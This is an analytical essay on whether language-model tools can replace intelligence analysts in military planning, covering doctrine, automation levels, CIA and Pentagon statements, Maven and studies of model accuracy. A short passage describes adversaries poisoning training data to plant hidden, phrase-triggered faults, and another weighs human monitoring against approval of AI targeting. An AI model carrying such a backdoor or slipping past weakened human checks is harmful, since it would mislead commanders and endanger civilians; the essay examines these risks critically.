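# Can AI tools replace intelligence analysts in military planning?

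## What analysts do in military planning, and what it would mean to replace them

An intelligence analyst helps a decision-maker by judging what collected information means, how far to trust it and what remains unknown. In a military headquarters, the decision-maker is a commander, and the decision is usually part of operational planning, the staff work that turns a military objective into a chosen course of action with targets, forces and timing. The staff compares several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission, before the commander picks one. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate text in response to instructions, can now draft many of the documents that analysts give to planners. Military staffs and intelligence agencies have begun using them for this, and some officials expect the models to take over much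 of the analyst's work.

How much of analysts' work AI tools could take over depends on what that work consists of. The definition of intelligence in the U.S. Army's *ADP 2-0* (2012) covers collection, processing, evaluation, analysis and interpretation, most of which happens before anyone writes the report that others see. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, groups the duties of intelligence staffs by stage of an operation. Before an operation, they describe the environment, estimate what the adversary can do and nominate targets. During it, they monitor events and warn the commander of threats, and afterwards they assess the damage. Both documents describe how the work should be done. Staffs short of time skip or shorten steps, and official doctrine allows some of this.

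### One suspected depot

Suppose a commander has to stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river, and the staff suspects that the brigade stores its artillery shells in a row of sheds outside a town. The steps in this example follow American, British and NATO doctrine.

Intelligence work begins with a question, such as where the shells are. The British manual *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* calls this stage direction, which means identifying what the force needs to know, ranking those needs and assigning collectors to them. The ranking matters because satellites and analysts are both scarce. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Insights and Best Practices Focus Paper* treats the commander's priority questions as the way to ration both collection and processing. At this stage the analyst produces a list of requirements, which involves judging which answers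 would change the plan.

The analyst lists signs for the collectors to look for, using judgment to pick ones that would distinguish an ammunition depot from a farm store. The collectors then obtain a satellite image of trucks and fresh earth banks, an intercepted phone call, and reports from two informants.

During processing, an imagery specialist labels the vehicles, a linguist translates the call, and a clerk files everything under the site's reference number. This work is mostly mechanical, but the man on the phone uses a word that can mean either "ammunition" or just "supplies". A careful linguist writes down both meanings, because if the translation includes only one, nobody who uses it later will know there was another.

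The analyst next evaluates the sources, a step that NATO's *AJP-2* lists separately, between collating the reports and analysing them. The two informants agree, but the analyst checks the provenance of each report (which source a statement came from, when, and through whose hands) and finds that both men heard the story from the same truck driver eleven days ago. Their agreement therefore doesn't confirm the story, because there is only one source. The driver was well placed to see trucks unloading at night but badly placed to know what was in the crates. The product is a rating with caveats about such things as reliability or age, and the judgment is how far to trust this driver on this particular point.

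The analyst can now write, with moderate confidence, that the sheds probably hold artillery ammunition. The analyst adds that it is unknown whether the shells are still there or whether farm workers still use the nearest building. The analyst reached this judgement after comparing it with other explanations, such as a fertiliser store or a decoy. According to the Congressional Research Service, US joint doctrine calls for analysts to guard against deception by confirming earlier conclusions with more than one method. A colleague thinks the earth banks are too conspicuous to be real and records the disagreement.

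The assessment feeds intelligence preparation of the battlefield, the study of enemy, terrain, weather and civilians that underlies the rest of the plan. The U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence's *ATP 2-01.3* (2019) divides it into four steps:

1. define the operational environment;
2. describe its effects on operations;
3. evaluate the threat;
4. determine the threat's courses of action.

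This work produces maps of obstacles, weather charts, lists of high-value targets, "situation templates" that show how the enemy would deploy under each option, and "event templates" that show where to look to learn which option the enemy has chosen. The depot sits on the southern road, which suggests a southern crossing, but if it is a decoy, the brigade may be coming from the north. Staff who can't tell which is true may make an assumption, but under *ATP 2-01.3* they must make sure the commander knows it is one. A staff that overlooks a valid enemy option can leave its own forces open to surprise and possibly defeat. The intelligence staff get help from engineers, who know the bridges; logistics officers, who know the supply routes; and the operations officer, who checks whether the supposed enemy plans would work.

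Planners can then build their own options. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) breaks planning into mission analysis followed by the development, analysis and choice of courses of action. One option might be to strike the depot and hold the southern bank. Another might be to leave the depot alone and keep a reserve that can move either way. The analyst tells planners how the enemy is likely to respond to each option, and has to judge how good each would still be if the sheds turned out to be empty.

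If the commander leans towards a strike, the depot has to go through targeting. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), analysts study a target as part of a system. Here they would assess how soon the loss would affect the guns, what reserves the brigade holds elsewhere, and how quickly it could replace the store. Their answers go into an electronic target folder, and the site moves from nomination to a list of candidates. If the risk of misidentifying a target is high, or civilians may also use it, the commander may choose to ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is meant to make the uncertainty clear, and its result does not bind the commander. A validation board then checks the target against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, while a separate no-strike list covers protected sites. The analysts' product is the folder,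 which contains their judgment that the thing at those coordinates is currently what the staff believes it to be. The note about farm workers, which could easily have been dropped from a summary five steps earlier, matters most at this stage.

After the strike, images show the roofs gone but no sign of the secondary explosions that burning shells would normally cause, so the ammunition had either been moved or was never there. The analyst's damage assessment has to cover both the physical damage and what changed for the enemy, which is harder to judge. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes how body counts replaced that judgment in Vietnam. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought them an effective measure of success.

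### Tasks and responsibilities

The depot case involves two kinds of work, tasks and responsibilities. The tasks are translating the call, sorting the reports, extracting place names, summarising the file and drafting the assessment. Each has an output that someone can inspect, and in principle it does not matter who or what produced it. The responsibilities are deciding how reliable the driver is, stating a confidence level, dissenting from a colleague, saying what is missing, and answering for the judgment if the sheds turn out to be full of grain.

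Defenders of replacement can fairly object that most of these responsibilities also result in text. A language model can write "moderate confidence", list gaps or draft a dissent on request. Experiments can at least partly settle whether those words deserve belief. They can't show that a model meets the last responsibility, answering for a judgment, because that takes someone whom the commander can question, whose reputation suffers from mistakes, and whom an inquiry can call. None of this applies to software, so the responsibility goes to whoever approves the output, whether or not that person is equipped to carry it.

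The division between the two lists is also less clean in practice. The analyst found out about the shared driver by reading two source records side by side, which is dull work. Someone who receives a finished summary has the same formal duty to judge the sources but much less information to judge them by.

### What a language model does with the file

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or word fragment from the text so far. Training on vast quantities of text sets the numerical weights used for these predictions, and further training makes the model follow instructions. The weights don't reliably record which document taught the model what, and they contain nothing about yesterday's intercept. Developers use retrieval to supply this material. Software splits the headquarters' documents into passages and indexes them, often by turning each passage into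 a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When an officer asks about the sheds, the software finds the closest matches and places them before the question, and the model answers from the combined text. Retrieval lets an answer cite the passages behind it, which makes its sources easier to trace. But a passage that the search missed has no influence on the answer, which reads just as smoothly without it. In the depot case, a search for "ammunition" might find both informants' reports but miss the source record that names the driver.

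### Four degrees of automation

"Using AI in planning" can describe very different arrangements. For the depot, four are worth separating.

1. The tool assists. Software translates the call, finds older images of the sheds and lists every report that mentions them. The analyst reads the originals and writes the assessment.
2. The tool drafts and a person rewrites. A model produces a first version. The analyst opens the sources, discovers the driver, lowers the confidence and signs a text that she could defend line by line.
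3. The tool produces and a person approves. Software generates the assessment, the enemy templates, the comparison of options and the target folder. An officer reads each one and accepts it or sends it back.
4. No person is involved. Software takes the depot from image to strike order.

In quasi-automated planning, the third degree, software produces each intermediate product and people mainly approve the results. The paperwork can look the same as when a human rewrites a software draft, since a named officer signs every document in both cases. The difference is whether anyone went back to the evidence, which takes time and access to the sources. The term "decision-support system" doesn't make this distinction. It means software that offers information or recommendations which a person may accept or reject, so it covers everything on the list short of full automation. US forces use the Maven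 Smart System, for example, to combine intelligence data and support targeting and planning, but saying that it "supports" decisions explains very little about how anyone works with it.

The degree of automation can also vary within a plan. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. A force might let software gather and analyse nearly everything about the depot while a commander chooses the option and a crew flies the mission. This design is less cautious than it looks, because the analysis also involves decisions, such as treating the informants as two sources or leaving out the farm workers. Even a commander who chooses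 freely between options based on that analysis has accepted those decisions without seeing them.

In *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley describe an experiment with such a chain at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Two students built AI agents, meaning language models with assigned roles and documents, to do the mission analysis that a staff of 14 students did by hand. One agent covered the general staff work and another the intelligence preparation, working from the intelligence annex, the base order and doctrine. A third combined their outputs into a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing courses of action. A fourth assembled the briefing without access to the original scenario documents. The human staff needed about five hours. The pair using agents needed two, one for setup and one to generate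 everything. Weist and Kepley insist on human validation and regard the agents as drafting tools. But an hour for that many products left the pair little time to rewrite them, so the exercise was closer to approving the agents' work than to using it as a draft. The briefing lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley traced to gaps in the agents' instructions. Because this was a classroom scenario, the order and annexes arrived complete, and no one had to check whether two informants had got their information from the same person.

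Approving assessments is a hard job in its own right. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial process control, pointed out that automation leaves the operator two tasks, monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, and that working out what has gone wrong requires cognitive skill. An officer who approves depot assessments must be able to spot a bad one, and people usually learn to do that by writing assessments. The officer may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants.

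### Automating tasks and cutting posts

Suppose the headquarters has ten analysts who spend 60 percent of their time on translation, sorting and first drafts, and that software takes over all of those tasks. Four analysts could then do the work of ten only if the remaining 40 percent stayed the same size and fewer people could do it as well. Neither condition is likely to hold. Faster drafting means more drafts to judge, and Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can add coordination work. The six analysts who leave would also take with them their knowledge of the river and the brigade, and they may well include the colleague who doubted the earth banks.

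Agencies have mostly bought the software to keep up with their workload rather than to replace analysts. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, describes decades in which the demands on American intelligence outgrew its capacity, as collection expanded faster than budgets, and says the agencies turned to AI to close that gap. If an office could read only a third of its reports and AI now lets it read all of them, it has automated many tasks without making any analyst redundant.

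Targeting is an example of what can go wrong when the two are confused. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies' capacity and draw effort away from high-risk cases. If software doubles the number of nominated targets and the headquarters halves the number of people able to vet them, each remaining analyst has four times as many candidates. The depot's folder would still be complete and signed, but it would be much less likely that anyone had asked about the driver.

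## The argument for replacement and the tools already in use

The best case for replacing analysts starts from how staff in an ordinary intelligence office spend their day, and it doesn't depend on software that thinks like an experienced officer. It has five premises.

1. Most analyst hours go to reading, sorting and drafting.
2. Language models do this work well enough, including for warning intelligence, the analysis meant to tell leaders in time to act that an attack or crisis is coming.
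3. What the models produce carries what a planner needs.
4. A person who has to approve it will catch the serious errors.
5. An opponent who automates will decide faster.

The conclusion is that most analyst posts can go, and that a force which keeps them will lose time it can't spare.

"Well enough" is a lower standard than it may sound, because analysts also make mistakes. Suppose an office issues 200 assessments a week, and 8 of them contain a serious error even after colleagues have read them. A model that makes 20 such errors in 200 drafts is much worse than the analysts, but an approver who catches 12 of them brings the office back to 8 with far fewer people. A weaker model would need a better approver. If the office uses its spare capacity to issue 400 assessments at the same error rate, 16 bad ones get through each week, which matters a lot if planners act on all of them.

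### If a premise fails

Failure of one premise doesn't sink the whole case for automation. It usually leaves a weaker conclusion standing.

| Premise that fails | What the others still support |
|---|---|
| 1. Hours | Software saves some time, but most of the job remains and few posts can go. |
| 2. Quality | Agencies can automate the tasks that models do well, such as translation, and keep analysts for the rest. If models fail only at warning, the warning staff stay. |
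| 3. Content | Planners can use the output as a guide to the file, but someone with access to the original reports still has to read them. |
| 4. Approval | People must rewrite drafts from the sources, which saves less time than approving them. |
| 5. Speed | Automation may still save money, but agencies can wait for test results before they cut posts. |

The fourth and fifth premises are also in tension. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* points out that coordination, source validation and approval still take hours or days, however fast drafting becomes. Suppose an assessment takes 24 hours from question to delivery, with six spent on reading and drafting. Software that reduces those six hours to one cuts the total to 19, about a fifth less. An agency that wants to go much faster has to shorten validation and approval, the checks the fourth premise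 relies on.

Evidence for the first premise tends to concern the amount of data. According to The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, the US agency that handles satellite imagery and maps was taking in 70,000 data points a second as of 2023, or about six billion a day. No workforce could read that much, so some automatic sorting is unavoidable. But most of that data never reached a human reader, so the figure doesn't show how much of an analyst's week goes to sorting rather than judging. Measuring that would require a record of how analysts spend their time.

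### What the CIA has said

The most prominent official claims come from the Central Intelligence Agency. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 9 April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that works on technology and national security.

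The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. Defense One wrote that the agency "used" AI to generate the report, which allows for a human editor. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) ruled out any human involvement in the writing, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called the report "fully autonomous". None of the three accounts gives the report's subject or length, or says whether anyone checked it before it went out or based a decision on it. Someone presumably chose the material and set up the software, so "without humans" can at most describe the writing.

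"Intelligence report" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either an analyst's assessment or a write-up of what a single source told a case officer. Ellis's claim, as reported, fits both meanings. Software that turns a case officer's notes into the standard format has done some drafting, which supports the second premise a little. Software that weighs conflicting sources and reaches a conclusion would support it much more.

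Semafor reports that he plans to have AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They would sort incoming material, flag trends, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analytic work. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents, and the agency would treat the tools as an "autonomous mission partner".

Ellis insisted that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but Defense One also reports him saying that it will help draft key judgments. These are the main conclusions of an assessment, usually placed at the top, and a busy commander may read nothing else. Choosing them means deciding which findings matter and how firmly to state them, which most people would call thinking. Ellis might still be right if analysts form their own view before they see the draft. If they read the draft first, they start from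 the software's selection of findings, and it takes some effort to notice what it left out.

Ellis also said that people will keep the important decisions. The agency's director made the same point in June. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that "only people can decide which path to follow". He didn't mention cutting analyst posts, and the managers of AI agents that Ellis described would still be officers. So the CIA's public position accepts parts of the first two premises but is far from endorsing the conclusion. It also doesn't specify how much of the analysis people will do before they decide.

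### The case for taking risks

Ratcliffe's speech argues mainly from the fifth premise. He said that adversaries are working to steal and exploit American advances, and that the country that best harnesses technology "will determine the global future". He thought it fair to compare the most advanced models' capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". Because adopting such technology always carries some risk, he argued, the agency should take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course as it goes.

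He said that buying a new piece of technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment, and by then the product was often out of date. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and it made nearly 400 in a recent half-year. It is also standardising its data so that software can search across the agency's holdings.

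Much of this is persuasive. Three years is a long time to wait for a translation tool, and in the meantime analysts can miss warnings in reports they have no time to read. But the agency can correct course only if it finds out that something went wrong. A linguist can spot a bad translation tool by checking a few pages, whereas a wrong assessment of an enemy's intentions may go unnoticed for months, or forever if events never test it. Ratcliffe's approach therefore suits tasks whose results people can check quickly. For the judgments that planners most depend on, the agency would first have to create a way to find errors, for example by recording the software's predictions and comparing them with what happened.

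The existence of a rival also doesn't show that faster analysis wins. A staff that decides sooner based on worse intelligence may strike the wrong targets. Speed helps when both sides' assessments are about equally good, or when the chance to act is so short that a rough answer now is more useful than a good one tomorrow. Ratcliffe's example of a short chance was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which he said was possible only within a window of minutes. He said the intelligence picture for that operation "had to be crystal clear" and credited the CIA with supplying it, but he didn't say what part, if any, AI played.

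### Delegating analysis

Writers in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal, have examined more closely what it would mean to hand analysis to software. In *ai and expertise*, William Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, defines intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to a service because they can't do the work firsthand. A planner can't go and look at the enemy's missiles, so a satellite takes pictures and someone interprets them.

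This definition gives defenders of replacement a good reply to the common objection that planners can't check what a model did with the evidence. Planners could rarely check what analysts did with it either, so they trusted the service. If that kind of trust was acceptable, extending it to software can't be wrong in principle.

The grounds for trusting an analyst and a model can differ. A planner can question an analyst and remember her mistakes. A model will also answer questions, but its explanation is more generated text and may not describe how it reached the assessment. Ten analysts also tend to make different mistakes, and one may notice another's, whereas ten offices that run the same model on the same file may well repeat the same mistake. As with the two informants, a commander who sees that all ten agree will feel reassured. This problem grows as more offices use the same model.

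In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues that the danger is moving too slowly. He says generative AI increases the pressure for radical change in how the agencies meet their customers' demands, and he proposes six forms of "software-defined intelligence", along with investments and policy changes to support them. Without change, he warns, the intelligence community may find itself "obsolete before it knows it". This risk differs from the one Ratcliffe describes. An agency could keep pace with China and still see its analysts replaced, without anyone having decided to replace them, if commanders would rather ask a chatbot now than wait until tomorrow for an assessment.

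Other writers want to change the order of the work. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), also in the CIA's journal, proposes a three-phase move from the traditional intelligence cycle to a system in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time and adapt to one another. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* describes the cycle as a product of the years just after the Second World War, when information was scarce and experts were concentrated in a few places. It objects to using AI merely to speed up each stage, and also complains that alternative explanations and the biases of sources don't accompany the finished document in the present system.

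That complaint counts against the third premise even when humans do all the writing. A live system that lets a planner click through from a sentence to its sources could do better than a printed assessment. But merging the stages also removes the handovers in the old sequence, which are slow partly because a new person looks at the file, and that person may be the one who asks where the informants got their story. If analysis and dissemination happen at the same time, planners may act on a first version while an analyst is still checking the sources.

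### Doubts about fitness for military use

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the same journal, challenges the fourth premise, warning that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and analysts may therefore give them too much weight. Models also produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and analysts who pass these on can spread an illusion of understanding. Human analysts write confident prose too, but clumsy or evasive writing in their drafts often shows where they were unsure, and experienced editors learn to question those passages. A model's draft tends to be equally smooth throughout, so it gives editors fewer of these clues.

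In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that commercial models are a poor basis for military intelligence and targeting because developers train them on enormous amounts of public and personal data that no military can fully inspect. An adversary could plant material in that data to influence how the models behave. The models are also unreliable, and a false identification in targeting can kill civilians. *Mind the Gap* recommends that militaries keep their systems separate from commercial models.

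Defenders of the tools can answer that an agency can test a model on its own files before relying on it. Testing will find ordinary weaknesses, such as poor handling of a dialect. It is much less likely to find a planted fault triggered only by a particular phrase in the input, because the testers would have to guess the phrase. A hidden fault does limited harm in a translation tool whose output a linguist samples every day, but it could do a great deal in software that ranks targets.

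### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to develop software that could recognise objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform that now covers much more of the process from sighting to strike.

The basic function of Palantir's software is to combine data. Satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, written reports and the positions of friendly units reach a headquarters in different formats, and staff used to follow them on separate screens. The software turns each record into an entry for a specific thing, such as a vehicle, building or battalion, links it to other records about the same thing and puts it on a shared map. Computer-vision models trained on labelled images mark possible tanks or launchers. An operator can select a mark, nominate it as a target, follow it through the stages of review and see which aircraft or guns could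 reach it.

Linking records is a kind of analysis. When a drone detects a truck at noon and a satellite detects one at two o'clock, a person or a program has to decide whether it is the same truck. If the software wrongly merges the two, the map shows one truck that looks better confirmed because it has two sightings. If it wrongly keeps them apart, the enemy seems to have an extra truck. Officers looking at the map would have no particular reason to suspect either error.

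After a vision model labels an object as a possible launcher, a language model writes the paragraph that a planner reads about it. In November 2024 Palantir, Amazon Web Services and the AI developer Anthropic announced that Anthropic's Claude models would be available to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir's platform. They described uses such as processing large amounts of complex data, finding patterns and helping staff review and prepare documents. An officer can ask a question in plain English and get an answer drawn from records that would otherwise take several searches to find.

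Maven has moved past the experimental stage. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in May 2025 that it had more than 20,000 active users. NATO bought a version for its operational command the same spring. The user count doesn't show how people use Maven, since it includes both those who open the map to check a friendly unit's position and those who approve targets on it all day.

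### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure in favour of cutting posts comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven over several years of exercises. With about 20 people, the corps's targeting cell matched the efficiency of the roughly 2,000-person cell that supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

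The claim that 20 people matched 2,000 was about efficiency, meaning how much targeting work a cell could get through. The comparison didn't establish that the 20 chose the right targets as often as the 2,000 had, or that they noticed as many civilians. The corps was also working in exercises, where the organisers decide what the enemy does and how much conflicting information arrives, whereas the staff of 2003 faced a real country and an enemy who was trying to deceive them.

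The saving also depends on who counts as part of the cell. Maven's users rely on people elsewhere who label training images, maintain the software, collect the intelligence and vet difficult targets. If some of the 2,000 did work that others now do outside the headquarters, the ratio overstates the saving. The saving could still be very large, since software that replaces hundreds of phone calls and retyped coordinates must save labour. The finding is good evidence that a few people can move many targets through a process, which supports the first premise for the clerical side of targeting, but it provides little evidence about the third and fourth premises.

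Part of the saving may come from faster sign-off. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported one targeting specialist's estimate that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, and neither is long enough to read the sources behind a target folder. Whether 45 seconds is acceptable depends on what others have already checked. A quick signature may be harmless if analysts have spent days on the folder, but if software has just assembled it, those 45 seconds may be the only time a person looks at it.

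### What the demonstrations show

Palantir has shown in public how a language model might handle a whole planning problem. In a demonstration video from 2023, an officer watching eastern Europe receives an alert that enemy equipment is gathering near friendly forces. The sequence then runs roughly like this:

1. The officer asks for more detail, and the software brings up imagery of the area.
2. The officer asks what enemy unit it might be, and the model suggests an armoured battalion on the basis of the equipment.
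3. The officer sends a drone for a closer look, which finds a tank.
4. The officer asks for three courses of action, and the model offers an air strike, long-range artillery or a ground team with anti-tank missiles.
5. The officer passes the options to a commander, who chooses one.
6. The software works out a route for the team, assigns equipment to jam enemy communications and helps turn the result into an order.

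In the demonstration, a person gives every instruction and a commander makes the choice, which is consistent with the promise that people decide. But the model identifies the unit and writes all three options, all of which attack it. The officer could also have asked for options such as waiting, watching the tank to find the rest of the battalion, or treating it as a decoy. However, nothing prompts a commander who receives three options to ask for a fourth, and under the doctrine described earlier, it was the analyst who worked out what else the enemy might be doing.

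A sales demonstration also shows the product under favorable conditions. In Palantir's video, the equipment really is there, the drone is available, and the reports don't contradict one another. The video is useful evidence of what Palantir thinks customers want, and it shows that software can link the steps, but it can't show how often the software would suggest the wrong unit.

### Which models run on classified networks

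Analysts can use AI models on secret material only if the models run on a network cleared to hold it. In 2024, Microsoft set up a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet. Later that year, Claude became available through Palantir on a system cleared for secret information. In February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

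The list has been changing since then. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved to drop Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military use, and Anthropic is contesting the decision in court. According to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026), President Trump later issued a memo telling defence and intelligence agencies to adopt a variety of providers quickly and to seek assurances that nobody will interrupt their access. Ellis has said that the CIA is also spreading its work across several vendors.

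These announcements show which companies have had permission to supply models, but not which model or version a given headquarters uses today, and agencies have reasons to keep that secret. This makes the second premise hard to judge, since a test of one model is only a limited guide to how another will perform. A policy of changing suppliers makes it harder. An office that replaces its model has to test the new one on the office's own files, and its approvers have to learn a new set of typical mistakes.

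### Letting software take the first step

In the demonstration, the model responds only when the officer asks a question, but an agent can work through several steps on its own, such as searching the reports, requesting an image, comparing weapons and presenting a finished option. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes Agent Network, a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

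The department's rules are moving the same way. Insurance Journal describes revised principles from June 2026 that envision AI initiating action in selecting targets while people monitor it, whereas people now take the first step. According to the same report, Trump's memo did not directly settle how much human involvement the use of AI tools requires.

Monitoring can be a weaker check than approval, depending on how the department writes the detailed rules. When approval is required, a distracted or overloaded approver delays action on a target, because nothing happens until someone signs. If the action proceeds unless a monitor stops it, the same distraction or overload lets it go ahead.

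## How well language models analyse intelligence and draft plans

People who approve or monitor a model's work have fewer mistakes to catch if the work is good. Both the quality of the work and the difficulty of measuring it depend on the task. A tester can look up how many people a gas attack injured, but there is no answer key for which of two crossings a brigade should use. For questions like that, the tester has to rely on a substitute, such as the opinion of a panel of experts or the plan's score in a computer game, and bad work can sometimes do well by those standards.

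### Answering questions from a pile of reports

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested soldiers on a task close to an analyst's everyday work. They gave 29 soldiers 50 news articles and half an hour to brief a commander on the April 2017 sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town. Fourteen had deepCOM, a tool built mainly on a language model. It answers questions in plain German with references, shortens articles, and labels the people, places and organisations in them. The other 15 had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search.

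All 50 articles contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. Another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were unrelated. The accounts also conflicted. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of it. Seven experienced military analysts created an answer key by doing the same task with keyword search and no time limit, which took them an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes.

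The soldiers with deepCOM scored 18.2 points on average, about 59 percent more than the 11.5 points scored by those without it. When they judged how likely various claims were, their estimates were also closer to the experts'. The advantage was clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as "insurgents" or "between 100 and 400". On tasks that called for a longer argument, the difference was too small to tell apart from chance. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool's benefit shrinks as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous.

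That may be right, but the data are only weak evidence for it. With groups this small, the study could detect only a large difference. On one of the argumentative tasks, the deepCOM users averaged 1.7 points and the other group 1.0, which would be a useful gain if it were real. Most of the argumentative tasks also came late in the session, when both groups were running out of time.

The experiment has three other limits as evidence about whether AI can replace analysts. Nitzl and colleagues compared people who had the tool with people who didn't, and never ran the tool alone. The answer key records what seven experts believed, so an error they shared would count as correct. And the attack was years old, so the model's training data probably included accounts of it. When the team tried other settings for the summaries, the model added too much knowledge from outside the articles. Training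 data wouldn't cover yesterday's intercepts, so an analyst working on them wouldn't get this help.

Nitzl and colleagues also suggest that the tool saves time, since the soldiers took 30 minutes and the experts nearly four hours. But the experimenters stopped both groups of soldiers after 30 minutes, so that comparison doesn't measure the tool's speed. One of the researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The team submitted the paper in December 2024, so the model is at least that old.

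### Drafts and verified reports

deepCOM shows a reference with each answer, which makes checking possible but doesn't mean that anyone has checked. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, looked at how much researchers know about this step. They reviewed 74 studies related to open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information. They found plenty of work on collecting and analysing material, and little on verifying it, reporting it or supporting a decision with it.

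More than 20 of the studies named hallucination, a model's tendency to produce false but plausible statements, as a concern. Only one measured how often this happened across the whole process of a system built for open-source intelligence. It reported a rate of 4 percent, under conditions that Palmieri and colleagues call favourable and non-reproducible.

For a planner, the meaning of a 4 percent rate depends on whether it counts statements or whole reports. If 4 percent of statements are invented and errors occur independently, a report with 25 statements has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one invention. If 4 percent of reports contain an invention, an office issuing 200 a week would have to find 8 bad ones on average. An agency can't work out how many approvers it needs until it knows which measure applies and what the rate is on its own files.

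The review also compares two cybersecurity tests that gave opposite results. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 91 percent, while 30 human experts averaged 72 percent. In the other test, models had to work through an analyst's job by sorting a stream of public reports, searching further on the important ones, and writing up the threat. None of them characterised complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept. Multiple-choice questions remove most of that work, because someone has already decided what matters and included the correct answer among the options.

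GPT-4o is an old model by now. Palmieri and colleagues picked their 74 studies partly by hand, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set. Agencies may also have error rates that they keep secret. A more lasting problem is that nobody was trying to fool the system in any of the studies of AI agents, whereas military intelligence has to assume that somebody is. An enemy can, for example, post photographs of trucks to make a model report a depot that doesn't exist.

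Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models help with collection and sorting while analysts stay responsible for verification, reporting and decision support. Their argument depends on a lack of measurements, so better measurements could overturn it. Until those exist, an agency that removes its verifiers would have to guess the error rate.

### Producing a staff's documents

Mission analysis looks like a better case for automation, since the order and the doctrine are written and the products follow a set format. In the staff-college experiment in Small Wars Journal, the two students used AI agents running on models equivalent to GPT-4.1. Their briefing reached 60 percent "equivalence" to the 14-student staff's, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on graphics. The section on intelligence preparation scored only 30 percent, because the agent described obstacles and enemy positions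 accurately in words but couldn't draw the maps. Weist and Kepley thought the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer than the staff's.

These numbers are hard to use because 100 percent means an exact match with the human products, so a briefing that repeated a mistake by the staff would score higher than one that corrected it. If the scale were applied strictly, even the clearer mission statement should have lost the agents points. Weist and Kepley don't say who did the scoring or whether the scorer knew which briefing was which, and they report only one run. A better test would have several officers mark both briefings blind against a list of problems the scenario's designers had planted in the documents.

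A small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had a language-model tool in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–2025. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes how they used it, based on student surveys and the vendor's usage data. The students used it mostly for mission analysis, early in the planning process. One artillery officer was much more enthusiastic about it when an exercise made him a logistics or information planner than when he was doing his own job. In the last and largest exercise, where many students worked in their own specialty, those who consulted the tool often found its answers redundant.

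Supporters of replacement can take this as evidence for their view, since a small staff could use a model to cover specialties it lacks. Weist and Kepley also thought their intelligence agent had filled a gap in expertise. But an artillery officer who finds an answer about his own field redundant at least knows that it is correct, while he may have no idea whether a useful answer about fuel supply is correct. Chapa and Cantu didn't score the answers, so their evidence can't show whether the ones officers found useful were right. If a headquarters cuts its specialists, though, the people left will be the ones who find the tool most useful and are least able to check it.

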